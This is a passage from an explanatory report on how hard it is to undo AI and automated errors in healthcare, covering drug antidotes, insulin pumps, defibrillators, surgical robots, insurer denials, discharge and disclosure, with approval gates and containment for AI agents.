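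Regulators have disagreed about andexanet. In the US, the FDA's *Update on the Safety of Andexxa by AstraZeneca* (2025) concluded that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. AstraZeneca asked to withdraw the licence "for commercial reasons" and ended US sales on 22 December 2025. The FDA gave higher clot rates for the trial, 14.6% against 6.9%. Its figures for deaths from clots imply a group of fewer than 500 patients, so the FDA probably analysed only some of those enrolled.

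Andexanet remains on the market in Europe. The British Society for Haematology's *Use of andexanet alfa* notes that the EU medicines agency's expert committee recommended renewing its conditional licence in April 2025. The drug also has a UK licence, but NICE, which advises the NHS in England on what treatments to fund, recommends it only for bleeding in the gut. AstraZeneca has announced that it will discontinue the five-vial pack in Ireland from 4 December 2026 but keep the four-vial pack, according to medicines.ie's *Ondexxya 200 mg powder for solution for infusion*.

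Mr Foster's treatment would therefore depend on where he lived. If his ulcer bled in England, the hospital could give him andexanet. In Utah it would probably use clotting-factor concentrate, which Oliver (2026), in *Andexxa Withdrawn from US Market*, calls the standard of care. In either place, doctors would also try to seal the ulcer. Andexanet had been the only drug with FDA approval for reversing apixaban and rivaroxaban (The Medical Letter, *Andexanet alfa (Andexxa) Withdrawn*, 2026). Doctronic's service, which can renew prescriptions for both of those drugs, opened a few weeks after andexanet left the US market. Anyone who counts on an antidote when deciding what an AI may prescribe should check regularly that hospitals can still buy it.

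### Treatments that nobody can reverse

Surgeons can sometimes reattach a severed finger within hours of the injury, but they can't restore a healthy kidney once a pathologist has sliced it. If the patient's other kidney fails, dialysis or a transplant can replace some of the lost kidney function. These treatments compensate for the loss rather than reverse it, and they are hard on the patient.

Radiotherapy damages cells while the beam is on, although the scarring may not appear for months or years. No medicine can remove the dose. But doctors usually divide a course into many sessions, which leaves time to find a mistake between them. If a physicist discovers after three of 30 sessions that the beam is slightly off target, the team can correct the other 27. The dose that healthy tissue has already received still reduces how much more radiation it can safely take.

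Cytotoxic drugs, which doctors use mainly against cancer, kill dividing cells, including healthy ones in the bone marrow and gut. Vincristine has no antidote once the body has absorbed it. For methotrexate, doctors can give folinic acid, which protects cells if treatment starts early but can't revive dead ones. People with arthritis are also at risk, because they take low doses of methotrexate once a week and a prescription mistakenly written for daily use can kill them.

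For treatments like these, hospitals depend on approval gates and containment. Vincristine is safe enough in a vein but almost always fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine. Many hospitals supply it in small drip bags because staff are much less likely to connect a bag than a syringe to a spinal needle. A hospital could similarly contain an AI agent by making the ordering system reject any order for daily methotrexate to treat arthritis, whatever reason the agent gives.

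### When stopping a drug does harm

The body adapts to some drugs, and stopping them suddenly can make a patient ill. Beta blockers such as metoprolol slow the heart by blocking adrenaline. Over time the heart compensates by becoming more sensitive to adrenaline. If a patient with heart disease stops taking them abruptly, the heart can race, and the strain can cause chest pain or a heart attack. Doctors therefore usually reduce the dose over a week or two.

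Steroids such as prednisone replace a hormone that the adrenal glands normally produce. After more than a few weeks of treatment, the glands may produce less of it and can need months to recover. A patient who suddenly stops treatment may have too little of the hormone to maintain their blood pressure, which can be fatal.

Stopping an antidepressant is rarely as dangerous, but it can cause dizziness, anxiety and sensations like electric shocks. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) pooled 79 studies and found symptoms in about 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant, including around 3% with severe symptoms, and in 17% of those who stopped a placebo. The drug therefore probably accounts for only about half of the cases among people who stop an antidepressant.

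A long half-life can help when a patient stops taking a drug. Paroxetine has a half-life of about a day, so less than 1% remains after a week. Fluoxetine turns into a substance with a half-life of roughly ten days, so about 60% of that substance remains after a week. This slow decline works partly like a gradual dose reduction, and withdrawal is usually milder. But slow clearance is a disadvantage if the patient has a bad reaction and needs the drug out of their body quickly.

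Suppose an AI agent puts the wrong patient on prednisone, and a pharmacist notices two months later. Stopping the drug abruptly could kill the patient, so the safe way to undo the mistake may be to reduce the dose gradually over several more weeks. If the pharmacist had noticed in the first few days, the patient could have stopped taking it immediately.

Restarting a drug can be just as risky. Clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, can cause a sudden drop in blood pressure in patients who aren't used to it, so someone who has missed it for more than 48 hours has to start again at a very low dose. If an agent wrongly stopped clozapine on Monday and the software restored the old medication list on Thursday, the dose on that list would now be dangerous. An undo command for medication should therefore check how long the patient has been on or off the drug, and refer the case to a clinician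 if that time exceeds a safe limit.

### Harm from delay

Delaying a treatment can also do lasting harm, as it could have for Mr Adams. One example is sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis* (2017), Vincent Liu and colleagues studied 35,000 patients from 21 emergency departments in northern California. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 9% higher odds of death. This was equivalent to about three more deaths per 1,000 patients with the mildest form, and about 18 more per 1,000 patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure had fallen dangerously low.

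These figures may not measure the effect of delay alone. Patients with vague symptoms tend to wait longer for antibiotics and may be more likely to die for other reasons. *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam and colleagues, 2018) reports a Dutch trial of about 2,700 patients, in which ambulance crews gave one group antibiotics before they reached hospital, roughly an hour and a half earlier than usual. About 8% of patients in each group died within 28 days. Few of the patients were in shock, however, so the trial doesn't rule out a large benefit for the sickest.

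A hospital can use these numbers to decide whether to hold an agent's antibiotic orders for a check. If the Californian figures do reflect the harm of delay, and that harm grows in proportion to the delay, a ten-minute hold would cause about three extra deaths per 1,000 patients in shock, but only one per 2,000 with the mildest sepsis. For the milder cases, a ten-minute hold is reasonable if a pharmacist actually reviews the order in that time. For a patient in shock, it would be better to let the software check for allergies and release the first dose immediately, and have the pharmacist review the order before the second.

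## How do devices that treat patients automatically limit harm they cannot undo?

Nobody could check every decision of a closed-loop insulin pump that adjusts its flow every five minutes, the way a pharmacist can check an antibiotic order before the first dose. The pump also can't undo a dose, because no one can take insulin back out of the body. It has to limit the harm instead, mainly by tracking how much insulin is still active and stopping the flow early.

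### Counting the insulin that is still working

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a control program. The pump supplies a continuous background flow of insulin, which the program raises or lowers. Many systems also give extra doses when glucose is high. Most users still have to tell the system about meals.

Insulin from a pump works slowly. The effect of a mealtime dose usually peaks one to two hours after delivery, according to Moser, Zaharieva and colleagues (2024), in *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. If the program relied only on the latest glucose reading, it would give another dose 20 minutes after the first because glucose would still be high. Together, the doses would push glucose far too low.

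To prevent this, the program estimates how much of the earlier insulin has yet to act, which doctors call insulin on board or active insulin. *AIDCare*, a 2026 paper on a prototype diabetes app, gives a typical formula for a mealtime dose:

*dose = carbohydrate ÷ grams covered by one unit + (glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit − active insulin*

The calculated insulin dose can't go below zero or above a fixed maximum. Suppose someone who isn't eating has a glucose level of 12 mmol/l and a target of 6 mmol/l, and one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 2 mmol/l. The formula gives three units. If two units from an earlier dose are still active, it gives only one.

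The estimate of how much insulin is still acting can be wrong. On the Omnipod 5 pump, it depends mainly on a setting for how long insulin acts, which can be set from two to six hours. If a clinician chooses two hours for a patient in whom insulin acts for four, the program will not count some insulin that is still lowering the patient's glucose.

The amount of active insulin shown on the screen can also mislead people. Moser and colleagues explain that the Omnipod 5 counts all the insulin it has delivered, but the figures displayed by the MiniMed 780G and CamAPS FX leave out background insulin. A nurse who switched one of these two systems to manual control might see almost no active insulin, although the program had been delivering background insulin at a high rate for hours.

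### Limiting and stopping the flow

Limiting each dose isn't enough for an insulin pump that can act 12 times an hour, because a limit of half a unit per dose would still allow six units in an hour. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a research design that instead limits the total insulin active in the body. As the estimated total approaches the limit, the program temporarily raises its glucose target, which suspends the infusion.

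A device can also hold back part of a dose. The iLet pump immediately delivers about 75% of the insulin it estimates a meal needs, then gives more or less over the following hours depending on sensor readings. If the estimate was too high, the pump can withhold what it hasn't delivered.

Automated insulin systems also stop delivery before glucose is low. The Omnipod 5 predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, and *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* reports that it suspends insulin automatically when that prediction is low. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes how CamAPS FX calculates the patient's insulin needs for the next 2.5 to 4 hours and adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes.

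Even if a device stops delivering insulin early, it may be too late if something suddenly increases the effect of the insulin already in the body, as exercise often does. Moser and colleagues therefore advise users to raise their glucose target one to two hours before exercise that is likely to lower their glucose. Raising it when exercise starts is less likely to help. People who haven't planned their exercise usually also have to eat some carbohydrate.

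The systems control glucose well despite these limits on how much insulin they can give. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants. People using automated delivery spent more than five extra hours a day at normal glucose levels compared with people using conventional insulin treatment, a difference of about 22 percentage points.

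### When the pump stops but glucose keeps falling

An invented case shows how much stopping the pump can achieve. Ms Grant's glucose is 9.0 mmol/l, but her sensor wrongly shows 14. Her target is 6, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 2, so the pump gives her four units instead of the 1.5 she needs. An hour later the sensor recovers, the program predicts low glucose, and the pump stops all insulin. Her glucose is now 7.0, which is normal.

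Suppose 25% of a dose acts in the first hour, 40% in the second, 25% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Ms Grant eats nothing, and her usual background flow of one unit an hour is just enough to keep her glucose steady.

| Time since the dose | Units from the dose still active | Glucose if the background flow continues | Glucose if the pump stops at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
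| 1 hour | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 hours | 1.4 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 hours | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 hours | 0 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

When the pump stops, three units of insulin are still active, enough to lower her glucose by another 6 mmol/l. Stopping reduces the fall by only 0.3 mmol/l in the next hour, because the background insulin the pump would have delivered also takes time to act. By the third hour the difference is large. At 3.0 she may be shaky and confused, but at 1.8 she could have a seizure or lose consciousness. In reality, her body would release hormones that resist the last part of the fall, so the lowest figures in the table are probably too low.

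Ms Grant also needs sugar to compensate for the insulin. If 10 g raises her glucose by about 2 mmol/l, eating that much at two hours would leave her at about 5.0 mmol/l an hour later instead of 3.0. But if she panics and eats 40 g, her glucose will rise sharply and the pump may deliver more insulin. Moser and colleagues warn that this can cause a second low.

An automated insulin program needs a way to distinguish sugar taken to treat low glucose from a meal. CamAPS FX lets users record the sugar as a treatment, so that the system doesn't give insulin for it. The Omnipod 5 has no such option, according to *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*.

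### Adding a second hormone

Some insulin pumps can counteract the insulin they have given because they also carry glucagon, a hormone that makes the liver release stored sugar. If glucose is low or about to become low, the pump stops the insulin and gives glucagon.

*Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* (Booijink, de Haan and colleagues, 2026) tested the Inreda AP, a Dutch two-hormone system that doesn't require users to announce meals. Twenty people aged 12 to 18 used it at home for two weeks and their usual treatment for another two, in random order. The analysis covered 15 of them, 11 of whom normally used a partly automated pump.

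| Median result | Two-hormone system | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range (3.9–10.0 mmol/l) | 74.9% | 61.3% |
| Time in the target range at night | 95.0% | 74.7% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/l | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Insulin per day | 57.3 units | 46.6 units |

The system kept participants in the target range for about three more hours a day. Time below the range fell from about 30 minutes a day to 12, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. Nobody had a severe low in either period. Participants received a median of 0.55 mg of glucagon a day. Four had nausea and one vomited, all during the training period before the two weeks began.

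The trial was small and short, and some of its researchers work for the system's manufacturer. The glucose readings for the two periods also came from different sensors, because the one sensor that participants wore throughout proved unreliable. Booijink and colleagues also report a benefit from a one-year trial in adults, in which the system raised average time in range by nearly 25% compared with usual care.

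Neither comparison shows how much of the benefit came from glucagon, which would take a trial of the same system with and without it. The adolescents received 23% more insulin a day from the two-hormone system, and glucagon may have made that safe by countering low blood sugar. If so, a blocked glucagon tube would be especially dangerous, because the patient would have more insulin and only sugar to offset it. Glucagon also works poorly when the liver has little stored sugar, such as after a long fast.

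### When the sensor fails

If Ms Grant's sensor falls off, the program has no readings to act on. The device then needs a fallback mode, the state it enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives the example of a device that loses its sensor, alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate.

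For insulin, a preset background rate is usually safer than stopping delivery. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours, as acids build up in the blood. But the preset rate can also do harm. If the pump had just stopped delivering insulin because Ms Grant's glucose was falling, switching to her normal background rate would restart it and could lower her glucose further.

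Patients can also come to harm while automatic control is off. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who spent 20 days on a fully automatic system and 20 on conventional treatment. One had an episode of severe low blood sugar during the automatic period, but it happened when the program wasn't running. A single case doesn't establish that the fallback was at fault, but it is a reason for testers to record what happens while automatic control is off.

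The FDA's guidance makes several recommendations for fallback modes:

- The device should detect unsafe conditions and tell the user that it has changed mode, and why.
- Nothing about the fallback mode should get in the way of a user who needs to take over safely.
- Designers should allow for the user's reaction time and training, and make sure that the user has access to the controls.
- The screen should show how much drug the device gave automatically, the recent vital signs and how to fix the problem.
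- Before automatic control resumes, the device should ask what treatment the user gave by hand, so that its safety limits take account of it.
- Manufacturers should test whether users can actually do what the fallback mode expects of them.

The fifth recommendation would prevent an easily overlooked error in the pump's estimate of active insulin. If a nurse injects two units while the pump is in fallback and nobody enters the dose into the pump, it will restart with an estimate that is two units too low.

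The guidance also recommends limits on the drug itself, including a cap on the total delivered over time that counts doses the body has not yet responded to. Its other recommended safety features are clear conditions for starting and ending automatic control, a data log and alarms, none of which reverses a dose.

The FDA's recommendations aren't binding. The guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and the FDA advises manufacturers to discuss designs that use it with the agency. The FDA does ask them to describe the model and its training data. It later added a cover note about new quality-system rules, which took effect on 2 February 2026, but the note did not change the advice on fallback modes.

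### Anaesthesia and blood pressure

The FDA's examples of closed-loop devices include machines that adjust an anaesthetic based on brain activity and pumps that adjust drugs or fluids based on blood pressure. These systems can correct many mistakes faster than an insulin pump can, because some of the drugs wear off within minutes. Noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, has a half-life of about two minutes, so only about 3% remains ten minutes after the pump stops. An anaesthetist or intensive care nurse is also usually close by.

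Some mistakes can't be undone even when the drug wears off quickly. Fluid that a pump has run into a vein stays there much longer than noradrenaline does, and a few minutes of very low blood pressure can permanently injure the brain. Two automatic devices can also work against each other. Many anaesthetics lower blood pressure, so if one device deepens the anaesthesia, the other could respond by giving more noradrenaline.

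Good automatic control can also hide a problem. If a patient were bleeding internally after an operation, their blood pressure would, without automation, drop and set off an alarm. A closed-loop pump might keep the pressure normal by steadily increasing the noradrenaline, and the team might not discover the bleeding until the pump reached its limit. The FDA warns of this effect and advises designers to show how much drug the device is giving, with alarms where necessary. For a blood pressure pump, an alarm for a rising dose may therefore be as important as one for the pressure.

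### Defibrillators and wrong shocks

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and gives an electric shock if it detects a rhythm that could kill the patient. It has to act within seconds, when the patient may already be unconscious, so there is no time for anyone to approve the shock first. Sometimes it shocks a patient who isn't in danger, because it mistakes a harmless fast rhythm for a dangerous one or picks up electrical signals from elsewhere in the body.

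An implanted defibrillator cannot undo a wrong shock, which is painful and often traumatic. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that in one large trial, patients who had a wrong shock were twice as likely to die. The shocks may have caused some of this difference, but these patients were also more likely to have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and may have been sicker to begin with.

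Some types of device give wrong shocks more often than others. The figures below come from *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) and earlier studies it cites.

| Position of the wire | Patients with a wrong shock in the first year |
|---|---|
| Under the breastbone, outside the blood vessels | 7.1% in the 2026 registry; 9.8% in an earlier trial |
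| Under the skin | 6.7–8.7% in routine use; 2.4% and 8.5% in two trials |
| Through a vein into the heart | About 2.5–5% in major trials |

These studies enrolled different kinds of patients, so the table can't show which device is best for a particular person. The risk also continues after the first year. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a 1996 study in which 18% of patients had at least one wrong shock within five years.

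The manufacturer added software to stop the device under the breastbone from mistaking signals from the heart's upper chambers for a dangerous rhythm. The share of patients who received a wrong shock fell from 9.8% to 7.1%, but the software probably explains only part of that improvement. The share with a wrong shock from this particular cause fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, which is 0.6 of the 2.7 percentage points. Boersma and colleagues suggest that more experienced doctors, better placement of the wire, and differences in programming and patients also contributed. The device's shocks still ended all 61 separate dangerous episodes that they were used to treat.

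The best evidence on reducing wrong shocks comes from trials in which defibrillators waited longer before treating. The heart sometimes recovers in the few seconds a defibrillator takes to charge. *State of the art of ICD programming* describes a trial in which 34% of the fast rhythms in one group stopped by themselves during charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds.

The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested two ways of making implantable defibrillators more cautious in 1,500 patients. In the first group, devices with the usual settings treated heart rates of 170 to 199 beats a minute after 2.5 seconds and faster rates after one second. In the second group, devices treated only rates of at least 200, after 2.5 seconds. In the third, they waited 60 seconds before treating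 rates of 170 to 199.

Compared with the usual settings, treating only the fastest rhythms cut the rate of first wrong treatments by 79%, and the longer wait cut it by 76%, according to Healio (2012). These treatments included both shocks and small electrical pulses meant to correct the rhythm. Deaths were 55% lower in the group treated only for the fastest rhythms and 44% lower in the group with the longer wait, though the 44% difference could be due to chance.

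An implantable defibrillator can be programmed with a hold period, a delay before it treats a fast heart rhythm. The delay is longest for the rhythms least likely to kill quickly. In the ADVANCE III trial, the device had to count more fast beats before it acted. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that this reduced inappropriate shocks without making patients more likely to faint.

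Many defibrillators can also try a gentler treatment first, a short burst of small pulses that may end a dangerous rhythm without a shock. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD* (2024) reports on a trial of this approach in 2,595 patients. Over five years, 14.6% of patients whose devices tried pulses first had a shock of any kind, compared with 19.4% of those whose devices went straight to a shock. The rate of first wrong shocks was 35% lower in the group that received pulses first.

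But the total number of shocks was not clearly different, because a few patients had many. The pulses ended the dangerous rhythm in 54% of episodes and made it faster in 3.7%. Clusters of repeated dangerous rhythms were about twice as common in the group that received pulses first. So a milder first step can cause harm, and it delays the shock for patients who need one.

### Robots that cut

Surgeons control most surgical robots by hand. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, rates most commercial systems at level 0, meaning no autonomy. But in the laboratory, robots can already carry out parts of an operation alone.

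*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI-controlled robot on part of a gallbladder removal. The robot had to grip the gallbladder, put clips on the tubes attached to it, and cut between the clips. It completed all the steps on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, without a person correcting it. The gallbladders came from pigs and had been removed from the animals before the test.

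These steps differ in how easily a surgeon could undo them. The robot can release its grip and try again, usually with no harm if it hasn't torn anything. A surgeon can sometimes remove a misplaced clip, but the clip may already have damaged the tissue. A cut is permanent. If the robot cut the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, instead of the small duct from the gallbladder, surgeons would have to repair or reconstruct the main duct, and the patient could have problems for years.

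The robot corrected its mistakes mostly by adjusting its movements. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes two AI models. The first, a planner, examined the five latest camera images every three seconds and chose the next instruction. If the arm was in the wrong place, the planner could send a correction such as "move right arm to the right". The second model turned the instruction into about two seconds of movement. Both had learned from around 17 hours of recordings of people performing the same 17 steps on tissue from 34 other pigs.

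This kind of correction has to come before the blades close, because moving the arm cannot restore a duct that the robot has cut by mistake. The planner was 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was necessary, but chose the right one out of 18 types only 70% of the time. While the arm is still moving into position, a wrong correction may add only a few seconds, because the planner can send another.

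Eight successes are encouraging but too few to establish that the robot is safe. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The test tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing. In a patient, blood could hide the duct, and breathing could shift it just before a cut. The robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison, which would be a minor drawback if it were safer.

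Researchers have gone further in automating tasks that are easier to reverse. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, describes a system that controlled the surgeon's camera throughout soft-tissue operations on living subjects. Compared with a human assistant, it gave the surgeon a better view and reduced their workload. If such a system points the camera the wrong way, someone can move it back, but even a brief loss of view is dangerous while the surgeon is cutting.

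The obvious place for an approval gate on a robot that cuts is just before the first clip. The gallbladder robot already stops for a person to load clips and change tools, so a surgeon could use one of those pauses to check that the robot has found the right duct. Surgeons who operate by hand are supposed to make the same check before they clip or cut anything.

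## Can a denial, a discharge or a disclosure be reversed?

Some AI mistakes harm patients without physical contact. An insurer's software can deny coverage for a treatment, a hospital's agent can discharge a patient too early, and either can disclose private information to the wrong person. Someone can later approve the treatment, call the patient back or delete the message, but by then the patient may have gone weeks without care, or the recipient may have read the message.

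### How insurers refuse treatment and reconsider

Many American insurers require prior authorization, which means they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval beforehand. The doctor's office sends a request with the patient's records. Software may compare the request with the coverage rules and recommend an answer, and a clinician at the insurer should review any refusal. A denial isn't an AI-initiated action if the clinician actually reviews it, but it is nearly one if the clinician signs whatever the software recommends.

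The patient then gets a notice that explains how to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of government-run Medicare, the insurer first reviews the case again. It normally has 30 days, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If it still refuses, the case goes to an outside reviewer, and the patient can then take it to a judge.

Few patients appeal a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by a health policy research group, found that these insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals, so insurers reversed about 9% of all their denials. The roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody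 appealed stood. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), a summary by the American Hospital Association, notes that the success rate of appeals was similar in earlier years.

KFF has since analysed figures that insurers publish themselves, in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*:

| Type of insurance | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
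|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves | 18% | 43% |

These numbers come from a different source, so the lower success rate for Medicare Advantage isn't necessarily a trend. The rate also varies widely among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Centene overturned 93% of the denials that patients appealed, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%, according to the trade publication Becker's in *Where prior authorization stands — and where data still falls short*.

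Doctors probably appeal their strongest cases, and an appeal may succeed because the doctor has added a record that was missing from the first request, so the figures don't show that two thirds or more of all denials are wrong. They also cover every denial, whether or not software recommended it, so they can't show whether AI makes insurers more or less accurate. But they show that an appeal process can work well for the people who use it and still leave most denials in place.

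### When the approval comes too late

Suppose Mrs Hill, who is 79, is learning to walk again in a nursing facility after breaking her hip. Software predicts she will need 14 days there. Her insurer stops paying on day 14, although her physiotherapist wants her to stay another two weeks. She can't afford the facility herself, so she goes home and appeals. On day 44 the insurer agrees it was wrong.

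It can now pay for the two weeks of physiotherapy. But Mrs Hill has spent a month mostly in a chair, and her muscles have wasted. She will probably need more than two weeks to get back to where she was on day 14, and she may never walk as well as she would have done. If she fell at home during that month and broke the other hip, approving the physiotherapy now would not undo that either.

Unlike most of the mistakes described so far, her case went wrong because the reversal took too long. A decision within two days would have helped her. The insurer told her about the denial straight away, so the detection lag was close to zero and better monitoring would have made no difference.

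If Mrs Hill had been able to pay for the facility, she would have stayed, and the insurer could have refunded her on day 44. A patient's savings can therefore make the same denial almost fully reversible rather than partly irreversible.

The families of two people who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023 over denials of this kind. The suit concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the families allege that UnitedHealth used AI to deny care in breach of the patients' insurance agreements. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an earlier investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the tool predicted,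 which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes Optum telling Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that staff base coverage on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. But if STAT's account of the 1% target is right, the prediction could determine the date in practice, whoever signed the decision.

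No court has ruled on who is right. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the families had asked for, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also by Becker's. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then gave the families until mid-September to submit expert evidence on whether the case can go ahead on behalf of all affected patients.

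Even if the families won completely, they would mostly get money, because a court can't go back and provide the rehabilitation someone missed in 2022. It can return part of a premium, and *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (August 2026) gives the amount members overpaid for their insurance as one measure of the damages.

### First results from Medicare's WISeR model

The Medicare insurance that the government runs itself has traditionally required prior authorization for very few services. That changed with WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), a test in which private companies use AI to evaluate requests. It applies to treatment from 15 January 2026 onwards, according to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* lists the six states involved as Arizona,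 New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS says a qualified clinician must review every denial.

The most detailed results so far come from about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing the government. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours but often didn't, and one request waited 83 days. Doctors and their staff described patients in tears from pain while waiting for spinal procedures.

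The Office of Senator Cantwell (2026) published similar figures from the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics. Approvals had taken one day for urgent cases and three for standard ones, but under WISeR both took 15 to 20 days. Nearly 100 patients were waiting for spinal steroid injections.

EFF is a campaign group that had warned about the programme from the start, and angry people are more likely to fill in a feedback form. The early months of any new system are also likely to be the worst. A count of denials doesn't show how many were wrong, and WISeR is meant to stop treatments that patients don't need. The delays are harder to defend, since they also affected patients whose requests were eventually approved.

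An unanswered request is in one way harder to reverse than a denial, because there is no decision to challenge. A doctor can resubmit a refused request with better records, but can only ring the company about one that has gone unanswered for three weeks.

The companies earn money from denials, so they have a financial reason to deny requests. CMS doesn't pay them for denials overturned on resubmission or appeal, which should discourage careless denials, but only if doctors challenge them. If doctors challenged denials as rarely as they do in Medicare Advantage, a company would keep its payment for most of its wrong denials. CMS also reduces payments to companies with low scores for speed and accuracy, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF.

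### Home care in Arkansas

The effects of a wrong decision are easiest to see when someone needs help every day. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Tammy Dobbs, whose case Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018, has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, wash and eat. The algorithm cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32.

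She and others sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. A state judge temporarily barred the state from using the algorithm to cut the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. According to the evidence, people had gone without food, sat in soiled clothes, missed exercises and become more likely to fall. In May 2018 the judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not properly notified the public before making the change.

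The case also exposed errors in the software. One version left out diabetes, and a coding mistake about cerebral palsy gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. An individual appeal would probably not have found either error, because a person who sees only their own result can't tell that the same mistake has affected everyone with their condition.

The orders could protect people's hours from then on, but couldn't replace the ones they had already lost. A cut of 24 hours a week comes to about 100 hours a month. Even if the state had later added those hours to someone's allowance, an extra visit in May couldn't replace a meal or a bath missed in February. A pressure sore caused by the lost care may heal with treatment, but a broken hip may not heal fully.

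### Discharge and triage

A hospital can readmit a patient it has sent home too early if someone realises in time that the patient is getting worse. A nurse on the ward might notice within the hour, but a patient at home usually has to notice, decide that it is serious and get back to the hospital.

In a 2017 BMJ study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues measured how often patients die soon after an emergency department sends them home. They looked at about ten million discharges of Medicare patients from American emergency departments, excluding people aged 90 or over and those who already had a diagnosis likely to shorten their life. Of these patients, 0.12% died within a week, or about 10,000 people a year nationwide. Heart disease was the most common cause. The death rate was 0.27% in the fifth of hospitals that admitted the smallest share of their emergency patients and 0.08% in the fifth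 that admitted the largest.

People made these decisions, not AI, and admission would not have saved everyone who died. The hospitals may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, although those with low admission rates appeared to have healthier patients. But the study suggests how hard it would be to learn from an AI agent's discharge mistakes. At a rate of 0.12%, an agent could discharge 800 patients before one died, and that patient might die at home without the hospital hearing of it.

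Calling patients the day after discharge could reveal mistaken discharges sooner, and an agent could make the calls. But the call would come too late for someone who deteriorates overnight, so a clinician needs to approve the discharge of a patient with chest pain beforehand.

Triage mistakes are quicker to correct because the patient is still in the building. If software puts someone with sepsis in the slow queue, a nurse can move them to the front in seconds. But the nurse can't recover the time they have already waited, and with sepsis each hour may matter.

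### Why deleting a message doesn't restore secrecy

Deleting a file removes one copy, but it doesn't make the information secret again if someone has read it or has another copy. A hospital can fully take back a disclosure only if it can show that nobody opened the message and no other system saved it. Otherwise the disclosure belongs in Waghmare and Sufi's irreversible class.

Suppose an agent releases a biopsy result to Mr Irwin's online account on a Friday evening, before his doctor has seen it. The result is his, and many patients would rather know at once. But if he reads that he has cancer and can't reach anyone until Monday, the clinic can't give him back the chance to hear it from a doctor who could answer his questions. If the result was another patient's, the clinic can correct the mistake, but he will still have spent the weekend believing he had cancer, and he will know a stranger's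 diagnosis.

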